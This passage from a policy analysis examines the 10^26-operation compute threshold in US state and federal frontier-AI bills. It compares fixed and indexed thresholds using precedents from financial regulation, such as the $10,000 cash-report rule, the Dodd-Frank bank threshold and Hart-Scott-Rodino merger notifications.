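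The Legislature foresaw that the definition might become inadequate. It wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be needed. For the time being, it wanted to avoid burdening those companies.

The findings also include praise for the principles in the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who had advised against relying on training compute alone. SB 53 follows that advice only in part, because training compute alone still triggers the lighter duties.

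New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, later that spring. Both define a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when the comparison was published in June. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states had enacted their laws by October 22, 2026.

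New York and Illinois kept California's compute threshold, although their legislators were evidently willing to depart from its law on deadlines, fines and oversight. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires outside audits of large developers.

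### The federal bills of 2026

A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought the figure back to Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined a frontier model by 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Unlike the state laws, it fully exempted developers with $50 million or less in annual revenue. It would have overridden state laws on AI development, but only for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

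*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it up, and on July 23 they introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the definition of a frontier model but changes nearly everything around that threshold. A "large" developer is now one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A new category of "very large" developers starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

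The bill would also let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. At least every two years, this official would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. The bill lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, although these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the official could not do.

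Neither the draft nor the bill had become law by December 2026. In September, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry on the bill-tracking service LegiScan listed only the bill's introduction and referral to committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

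Trahan published a summary of the new version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted a week later that the bill text had not been published, so it is unclear whether the new version keeps 10^26. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then have majorities in both chambers.

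| Measure | Use of 10^26 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Reporting, until Commerce set its own conditions | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce reporting rule (September 2024) | Quarterly reporting | Proposed but never final |
| Export-control rule (January 2025) | Licence to export model weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Definition of a frontier model | In force |
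| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | Definition of a frontier model | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Definition of a frontier model | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Definition of a frontier model | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Definition of a frontier model, with a power to raise it | Not passed; sponsor rewriting it |

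Two federal measures from 2026 do not use the 10^26 threshold. One of them, Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary review of new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the government decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their cyber capabilities against classified benchmarks. The presidency, where the threshold originated, has moved to testing capability directly, which is practical here because the review covers finished models.

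The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. It would cover systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill was still in committee in late November. Neither measure has replaced 10^26 in a law that uses it.

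### Why the number outlived the order

Legislators did not explain in the laws why they kept using a threshold from a revoked order, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from the texts and the sequence of events.

Legislators had no obvious alternative. The only other established compute threshold was the EU's 10^25, which would have covered models already on the market and developers with much smaller budgets. California's Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to spare smaller companies. Drafters who preferred an intermediate figure, such as 3 × 10^25, would have had to justify it with very little public data on how much compute developers use. Copying 10^26 did not require the same justification because that figure had a federal precedent.

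States also had good reason to match one another's thresholds. The same few companies sell their models in every state, and if thresholds differed, a model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in another. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, the act requires it to align them with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes.

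The Future of Privacy Forum found that the federal draft closely tracked the state laws, the first of which was California's. California's review could therefore become circular if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Its reviewers would have to look to a federal definition that followed California's own, which had come from the revoked order. Agreement between these laws is weak evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because it mostly reflects later drafters' familiarity with the earlier texts.

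Another possible reason is the compliance work that developers had already done. Some had answered the Commerce survey in 2024, and since the start of 2026 the largest have had to publish safety frameworks under SB 53. This work probably mattered less than it did for swap firms, which had planned their trading around $8 billion. An AI developer that has worked out its training compute can compare the total with any threshold, and a small change in the number would alter the duties only of developers near 10^26.

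The difficulty of passing any law seems a stronger explanation. Obernolte called the progress of his package "a frustratingly slow process," even though he had a co-sponsor from the other party. Legislators have to save their effort for the disputes that could defeat a bill, such as whether federal law should override state law. Using a threshold that most people in the debate already know gives them one fewer thing to argue about. This would also explain why the bills differ so much on revenue, deadlines and penalties but agree on compute.

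### What happens when nobody acts

The swap threshold was also a provisional number that became permanent, but it would have fallen if the CFTC had not acted three times to keep it at $8 billion. Under Biden's order, the compute threshold stayed at 10^26 unless Commerce replaced it, and under SB 53 it also stays there by default.

For this reason, nobody has had to defend 10^26 as the CFTC had to defend $8 billion. The CFTC's analysis had gaps, but critics could see and attack it. The nearest equivalent for 10^26 is a short request for comments in a proposal that Commerce never completed.

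The number has also become harder to change as more states have adopted it. The CFTC could have moved the swap threshold with a single rule, but changing the 10^26 threshold nationwide would now require separate action in California, New York and Illinois, or a federal law that overrides all three. A state that acted alone would lose the benefit of matching the others.

The swap regulators also benefited from the delay because they kept receiving trade data while the phase-in level applied. Commerce's quarterly notifications might similarly have shown how many companies were planning training runs above the compute threshold. The companies' answers would have been confidential, but the department could have used them when updating the threshold.

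SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must list the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but it does not have to include the amount of training compute. California's reviewers will have to advise on a compute threshold without getting that figure from the developers it covers, unless they volunteer it.

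## The case for a fixed number

Legislators have kept 10^26 largely by default, but there are also good reasons to leave a threshold alone. Developers can plan around a fixed number, and outsiders can check it. If the number is in a statute, a legislature has voted for it and a court is unlikely to strike it down. US financial law has two fixed thresholds, one from 1972 and one from 2010, that are old enough to show how well such numbers work over time.

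Some people who make these arguments would still update the number occasionally. The Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praises SB 53's thresholds for their "clear and narrow scope" and mentions that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among those who recommended 10^26. But it also expects the compute threshold to need repeated updates. In 2018, by contrast, the CFTC refused to adjust the swap threshold for inflation, partly to help firms plan.

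### California's own criteria

Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code lists criteria that the state's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the law will cover them. The test should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

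Suppose a developer decides in December 2026 to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in early 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10^26, the developer knows at that point that the model will be covered unless the Legislature amends the act. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, coverage would depend on whether a competitor first finished a run of more than 3 × 10^27 operations, and the developer might have no way of knowing that.

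Early notice matters to governments too. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that someone could steal a model or do harm with it before its capabilities are known, but a compute threshold can trigger a risk assessment before training begins.

An early version of SB 1047 shows how trying to keep a test up to date can complicate it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match a 10^26 model from 2024 on common benchmarks. The second test would have kept pace with algorithmic efficiency, but developers would have had to predict the scores of models they hadn't built and compare them with the scores of models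 from an earlier year. The State Assembly later removed this second test.

A fixed threshold is also easier to verify than one set relative to the world's largest training run, because an outsider only has to estimate the compute used to train the model in question.

Even so, the three criteria support using training compute more than they support fixing the number. If a statute set the threshold at 10^26 for 2026 and 2 × 10^26 for 2028, a developer could plan just as far ahead, and an outsider could check the result just as easily. Predictability is a reason to avoid relative thresholds and sudden changes by a regulator, but not to avoid a schedule published years in advance.

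### What a vote adds

The argument from legitimacy applies only to numbers that a legislature wrote itself. A statute is harder to pass than a regulation is to issue, and opponents have more chances to stop it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that the effort of passing a statute brings more democratic legitimacy and "legal resiliency." Voters know who supported the number. If a legislature instead gives an agency very broad power to define a frontier model, unelected officials decide which models to regulate.

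A fixed number has a legal advantage because an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and a company can ask a court to rule that the agency exceeded them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a federal law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors." In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted this to mean motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable.

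The department would have a weaker case today. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that made courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal law. A court would now decide for itself which reading was better. If Congress had written "3 horsepower" into the law, the manufacturers would have had little to argue about. Writing a threshold of 10^26 operations into an AI reporting law would similarly leave developers little to argue about.

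This advantage mostly disappears if the legislature explicitly tells an agency to set the number. *Loper Bright* does not prevent that, and the FRONTIER Act, for example, includes an express power to raise the compute threshold. The legal argument is therefore strong mainly when an agency stretches an old statute to cover new models.

A related claim is that lobbyists find it harder to move a statutory number than an agency's, though the two older financial thresholds suggest that this is often wrong. The claim seems plausible because a company would have to win over two chambers and a governor or president instead of a handful of commissioners. The CFTC and the SEC, for example, raised a proposed $100 million threshold to $8 billion in less than two years without a vote in Congress.

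### Whether a fixed threshold should cover more models each year

One could argue that a fixed compute threshold should cover more models over time, though critics usually treat this as a defect. As algorithmic efficiency rises, developers can train a more capable model with the same 10^26 operations. The Reason Foundation uses a doubling time of 16 months for efficiency, which is slow by recent estimates. Even at that rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2029 would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^26 in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53. If models at the threshold were dangerous enough to report in 2025, those at the threshold in 2029 will be more so, however many companies can afford to train them.

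The Reason Foundation and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* both accept the premises of this argument, but neither draws its conclusion. Both are concerned with models below the threshold. At the same rate of progress, a developer in 2029 could match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^25, and would have nothing to report. The argument is therefore a good reason not to raise the threshold, but it also implies that lawmakers should be lowering it. A fixed number is then a compromise that avoids the burden of frequent changes.

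Belfield takes the opposite view of the threshold's purpose, writing in 2024 that it was "intended to rise over time" so that it would affect only a small number of frontier systems. California's law is closer to this view, because it directs reviewers to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development."

Whether a threshold should stay fixed depends largely on whether the law is meant to cover dangerous models or unfamiliar ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that 10^26 was chosen partly because a model from a training run larger than any before it would be unfamiliar. Once regulators have seen dozens of models of that size, they learn less from each new one, and a fixed threshold collects more and more reports on models they already understand. But a well-understood model can still help someone build a weapon.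 For a law about catastrophic risk, danger therefore seems the better criterion, and it favours a fixed or falling threshold over a rising one.

### The $10,000 cash report, unchanged since 1972

American banks, casinos and some other businesses must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set this threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, which means the threshold had lost 86 percent of its real value. The American Bankers Association (2024) traces the $10,000 figure back 80 years and puts the equivalent at nearly $170,000.

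Businesses filed 12.9 million of these reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation explains only part of the increase. Software has become better at spotting several small transactions that add up to more than $10,000, while the shift from cash to cards has probably reduced filings. But GAO estimates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut them by 65 percent in 2023.

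The businesses that file the reports bear most of the burden, but the cost to them is unclear. An official estimate works out to about $3.40 per report, while some of the banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed estimated between $10 and $81. For 20.9 million reports, the total would be between $71 million and $1.7 billion a year, though the upper figure comes from firms that would like to file fewer reports. Customers also lose some privacy and sometimes come under suspicion. Some people split up a cash transaction to avoid the report, which can be a federal crime, and financial institutions reported more than 500,000 suspected cases in 2023.

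Because the threshold was not adjusted for inflation, the police got more data every year without a new vote, and most would like to keep that arrangement. GAO estimates from a survey that 76 percent of law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports think a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime.

In 2023 these agencies looked at fewer than 3 percent of the reports filed over the previous decade. GAO takes this as a sign that the Treasury could cut the number of reports without losing much. That is probably right, but the low rate of use is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators search the reports as an archive and don't expect to open most of them. According to the IRS (2026), its criminal investigators alone ran about 866,000 searches of the reports a year in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Agencies were also only somewhat more likely to look at reports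 of large transactions. They looked at 3.4 percent of reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below.

GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that the volume of reports could and should be reduced, and that it was making analysis slow and expensive. Congress ordered exemptions that year, but many banks now find it cheaper to file a report than to document an exemption. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, considered a higher threshold in 2004 and asked for views again in 2019, but did not change it. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report to Congress by January 2022, a deadline the department missed.

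In January 2026 a House committee voted 30–24 for a bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). A $30,000 threshold would still be less than half of GAO's inflation-adjusted figure. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

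The only change that has taken effect lowered the threshold. Since early 2025, FinCEN has used temporary orders to make some money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses near the Mexican border report much smaller cash transactions. The current order covers transactions of $1,000 or more and runs until March 2027, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). The threshold is still $10,000 everywhere else.

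### The $50 billion bank threshold, which lasted eight years

The second fixed number was replaced much sooner. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 automatically applied stricter safety rules to every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress passed a law raising the threshold to $250 billion in two stages. The vote was 67–31 in the Senate and 258–159 in the House (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Financial Services Regulatory Reform Legislation*, 2018).

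The change released five US banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets from the stricter rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. The Federal Reserve could decide which rules to apply to another 11 banks, with up to $250 billion in assets.

Congress raised the threshold because it had changed its mind about which banks were risky enough to need the rules, not to keep up with inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified a threshold of just under $58 billion. Supporters of fixed numbers can fairly cite the change as an example of the amendment process working as it should, because the new number was in a public bill and every member had to vote for or against it.

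A deliberate change to a threshold can still be a mistake, and if it is, the harm falls on different people. The old threshold imposed costs on medium-sized banks that arguably didn't need such close supervision, while the new one leaves depositors and the deposit insurance fund with more of the risk. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, so the stricter rules no longer applied to it automatically. Whether the old rules would have saved it is disputed.

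In October 2026 the Federal Reserve was planning to raise its thresholds so that banks could grow larger before facing tougher standards (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). By December it was also considering indexing the fixed dollar amounts in its own rules every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Regulators with long experience of fixed numbers are evidently becoming less willing to keep them, although banks that want looser rules have encouraged this.

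### Why the agency's number outlasted the statute

Thresholds set by statute are not reliably harder to change than those set by regulation. Congress raised its $50 billion threshold after less than eight years, while the Treasury has kept its $10,000 threshold for 54 years, even though it could have changed the figure without a new law.

The difference probably has more to do with who pays. The bank threshold imposed heavy duties on a small group of large companies, each with good reason to lobby Congress. A cash report costs a few dollars, or perhaps a few dozen, and the police defend the requirement. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that a fixed number lasts longest when it triggers a light duty and someone in government values the results.

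SB 53's duties are fairly light, like those of the cash report, but they fall on a few wealthy companies, as the bank rules do. As long as the duties stay light, those companies have little reason to fight over the 10^26 threshold. That could change if legislators attached licensing or heavy testing requirements to the same threshold.

### How the two numbers in SB 53 will age

SB 53's $500 million revenue test is also a fixed dollar amount, which inflation will erode slowly. At 3 percent a year, it would still be worth about $370 million in today's money after a decade, although AI companies may outgrow it much faster than inflation erodes it.

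The compute threshold will become outdated far more quickly than one set in dollars. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the value of $10,000 by 86 percent. If the number of operations a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the trend Heim and Koessler reported, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations will fall by the same proportion in six years.

SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which goes out of date more slowly. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross 10^26 operations, but they will have only the law's lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million. A fixed compute threshold is therefore easier to defend in SB 53 than in a law that puts every duty on every developer above it. The revenue threshold doesn't help with capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

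The main objection to a fixed number is that it becomes outdated without anyone noticing. Its defenders can reply that a legislature amends the number openly, whereas an index can change a law's reach every year without anyone deciding to. The cash report weakens both arguments. Many people noticed that $10,000 was out of date, and the auditors said in 1994 that there were too many reports, but no amendment followed. The annual review in SB 53 should make an outdated number hard to overlook, but it can't make the Legislature change it.

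Fixed numbers in computing rules have also become outdated before. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years.

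Those revisions came when the controls threatened American companies' sales. Developers that have to file reports will complain similarly if a compute threshold covers too many models, but perhaps nobody will complain if it misses dangerous ones.

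## The case for an indexed number

In 1972 the US Treasury set the amount above which banks must report cash transactions. Officials then left the number alone for half a century, and inflation cut its real value to a seventh of the original, though nobody voted for that change. Indexing the number to inflation would have kept the rule close to what the Treasury decided. An index also changes the law over time, but at least in a direction that someone chose.

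The difficulty with indexing is deciding what the formula should follow. A threshold in dollars would naturally follow general inflation. A threshold in training compute could follow at least three other measures, one of which would lower it while the others would raise it.

### Four indices and what each holds constant

Indexing a sum of money to general inflation preserves its purchasing power, which suits revenue tests and fines. Computing operations don't lose value when prices rise, so multiplying a threshold of 10^26 operations by a consumer price index would serve no clear purpose.

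An index based on the price of compute keeps the cost of reaching the threshold constant. If a developer needs $100 million to reach it in the first year, a developer will still need $100 million in the fifth, however much chip prices fall.

Indexing the threshold to the largest training run ties reporting to a model's distance from the frontier. The EU AI Act already expresses this idea in words, since, as Maldonado points out, it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A numerical version would have the odd side effect of letting the developer with the largest training run raise the threshold for all its competitors.

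A threshold meant to capture a constant level of capability should be indexed to algorithmic efficiency. It has to fall as developers get more capability out of each operation.

The table starts each index at 10^26 operations. The inflation rate is an assumption. The other rates are estimates collected in Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By these estimates, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every 7 months, and the efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8.4 months.

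| Index | What stays constant | Change per year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General inflation | Purchasing power | Up 3% | 1.06 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Price of compute | Budget for a run at the threshold | Up 39% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| Largest training run | Distance from the frontier | 3.3 times higher | 1.1 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^28 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability | 2.7 times lower | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^23 |

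After five years, the highest threshold is more than 50,000 times the lowest, although a legislator could describe any of these indices as keeping the law up to date.

The rates are also uncertain, some much more than others. Scharre gives a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 2.9 years for the doubling of price-performance, which would put the price-indexed threshold between 3.3 × 10^26 and 8.7 × 10^26 in year five. A drafter could accept that much uncertainty. For the doubling of efficiency, the range is 5.3 to 13 months, and the efficiency-indexed threshold in year five could be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^24.

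Estimates of efficiency also change as researchers find new ways to measure it. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 in two years. At Scharre's rate, the threshold after two years would be five times that. A statute can track consumer prices by naming an official monthly statistic, but an efficiency index would depend on which research paper the regulator trusted.

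Scharre doesn't recommend any one index. The threshold might have to fall if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous, or rise if regulators wanted to watch only the most advanced models. Scharre also sets out a case for keeping the threshold at 10^26 as a safeguard against future efficiency gains.

### How a dollar amount becomes a compute threshold

A law that sets a minimum training cost contains a price index, even if the word "index" never appears. Lawmakers choose a sum of money, and the number of operations follows from a short formula:

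C = D / p

Here C is the threshold in operations, D is the dollar amount in the law and p is the price of one operation. As p falls, C rises.

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, like the Nvidia chips in the earlier example at 40 percent utilisation. It completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations and $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25. If prices fall 30 percent a year, $100 million buys about 10^26 operations after one year and 4 × 10^26 after five. The trend Scharre used works out to a fall of 28 percent a year, which gives 3.8 × 10^26 after five years.

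The starting price also matters, and it is hard to estimate. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, while Scharre put it at $155 million. On the first estimate, $100 million already bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations that year. On the second, it bought only 6.5 × 10^25 and wouldn't have bought 10^26 until some time in 2025.

A law can also raise D with inflation. At 3 percent a year, $100 million becomes $116 million after five years, which raises the compute threshold by 16 percent. Cheaper computing has multiplied the threshold by five in the same period. The main index in a cost threshold is therefore the requirement that developers use market prices, and the inflation clause matters little.

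### SB 1047's two conditions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would have had to make a reasonable assessment of that cost. The dollar amount would have risen each year from 2026 with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100.

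Because a model had to meet both conditions, the effective threshold was the higher of 10^26 operations and the number of operations $100 million could buy. At the $2 price, 10^26 would have been higher for about a year. After that, the cost condition would have set the threshold, which would have risen whenever chip prices fell. The threshold could rise automatically, but it could not fall below 10^26 unless someone changed that figure.

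Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the number of operations by regulation from January 1, 2027. If it missed the date, the original definition would have continued until it acted. Biden's executive order had the same kind of fallback, which left its threshold unchanged. SB 1047's threshold would still have risen without agency action, because the cost condition did not depend on the agency.

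The agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) noted that the Legislature might therefore have to change the law if a run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous. The fixed cost threshold also limited the agency's ability to cover smaller models. If the agency had decided in 2027 that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, lowering its compute threshold to that level would have brought in no additional models, because a run of that size cost somewhere between $7 million and $16 million even in 2024.

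Conversely, the same analysis suggested that rigorous testing of models trained with 10^26 operations might make no sense in five years if models a thousand times larger existed by then. The committee wanted the agency to be able to move the compute figure in either direction, but the cost condition let it move the figure in only one.

This was partly deliberate. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, explained the $100 million condition by saying "we're not looking to cover startups," according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. A later amendment added a second cost condition, of $10 million, for anyone who fine-tuned an existing model. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's supporters, described this as permanent protection for open-source developers and stressed that no government agency could change it. Small firms worry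 about regulators who can lower a threshold, so the lack of flexibility helped win support for the bill.

The cost condition made the bill slightly harder to apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that a developer would need to know the market price of compute to know exactly where the threshold was. He thought this was a small drawback, worth accepting to make it obvious that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies.

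An earlier version of the bill had something closer to an efficiency index, the test that compared new models with those trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. A footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis records that the words "in 2024" were a drafting leftover and that the bill's author had agreed to delete them, though they were in the version that the Senate passed. The date held the test at the 2024 level of capability; without it, developers would have compared a new model with whatever 10^26 operations could produce at the time, and the standard would have become more lenient every year.

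In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. This objection applies to any threshold based on size or cost, indexed or not. But in a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom also asked for a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself," which is roughly what supporters of indexing want.

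### Why cost disappeared from the state laws

SB 53, the bill that followed, had no cost condition when Wiener introduced it, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. The Assembly committee then added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to answer opponents, according to a later analysis by the same committee. The revenue test served the purpose for which Wiener had originally used training cost.

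New York kept a cost condition for longer. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained by distillation, meaning on the outputs of a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The act had no inflation clause, so D would have stayed at $100 million while p fell.

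The definition of compute cost became narrower as the bill progressed. An earlier version from the New York State Legislature counted all the compute used to train a model, at average market prices. The later text counted only the final training run, at published prices. Published prices are easier to check, but counting only the final run leaves out earlier runs and experiments, which can be a large part of the total cost. Scharre cites an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's final run, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had spent $100 million on training the model.

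Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed the $100 million condition and the rule on distilled models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, kept the 10^26 threshold and made the heavier duties depend on revenue of more than $500 million.

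Public explanations for dropping the cost condition itself are hard to find. Hochul's approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, covers safety frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but does not mention cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* mentions one potential benefit, easier compliance for developers that operate in several states.

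The cost condition was most likely removed because California didn't have one. It had been law for about three months, far too short a time to show whether it worked. Its removal is therefore weak evidence about cost thresholds in general, and the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would reintroduce one.

Replacing the cost test with a revenue test changed who has to comply. A start-up that spends $300 million on one training run before it has any customers would have had every duty in the first RAISE Act. Under the amended act, it has only the lighter duties until its annual revenue reaches $500 million. A company whose 10^26-operation run costs $60 million would have had no duties under the first version but now has to publish a transparency report.

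### Merger notifications, indexed to the economy

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which has a much longer record, requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a large merger. The basic threshold stayed at $15 million for about 25 years, until a law that took effect in February 2001 raised it to $50 million. That law also required the FTC to adjust the threshold every year from 2005 in line with changes in gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy.

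By 2025 the threshold was $126.4 million, but it would have been roughly $85 million if it had been indexed to consumer prices. The economy grows in real terms as well as through inflation, so a threshold that keeps pace with it also rises in real terms. Congress could have defended either index, but its choice means that deals between roughly $85 million and $126 million go unreported. The threshold can also fall, as it did in 2021, from $94 million to $92 million, after the pandemic shrank the economy.

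The 2001 increase in the threshold let researchers see what firms do when a reporting duty disappears. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared mergers that the new threshold exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. If companies had merged more after 2001 for an unrelated reason, such as cheap credit, larger mergers should have become more common too. Wollmann also separated mergers between competitors from the rest, because those are the most likely to harm customers.

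Notifications fell by about 70 percent. Investigations of newly exempt mergers dropped almost to zero, although the authorities could still challenge any merger they found out about. Mergers between competitors then became more common among the newly exempt deals, with no similar rise among deals that companies still had to report. Apparently the duty to notify had deterred some companies from merging with competitors. The study counts mergers but does not measure what happened to prices afterwards, so some of the additional deals may have been harmless.

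This is awkward for supporters of indexing because the increase did little more than make up for inflation. At consumer prices, $15 million in 1976 was equivalent to about $47 million in 2001, so Congress did in one step what an inflation index would have done gradually. Even so, the authorities stopped receiving notice of a whole class of mergers. An index can preserve a threshold that was badly set to begin with, and in this case the erosion of the threshold had probably made the law work better.

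Annual indexing also meant that nobody had to respond to the evidence. The threshold was $90 million when the study appeared, and the formula has raised it by 40 percent since then. A CFTC commissioner who wanted to extend the phase-in for swap dealers at least had to sign an order and give a reason.

AI developers might react differently, because SB 53's transparency reports are public and a developer can't take back a published safety framework as easily as it can skip a filing. But the regulator would have the same problem. If a rising compute threshold exempted a risky group of models, the reports that could have revealed the mistake would stop at the same time.

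### The bank regulator's 2025 rule

Like the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, has become keener on indexing. In November 2025 it adopted *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a rule that raised some dollar thresholds and provided for regular future adjustments in line with consumer prices.

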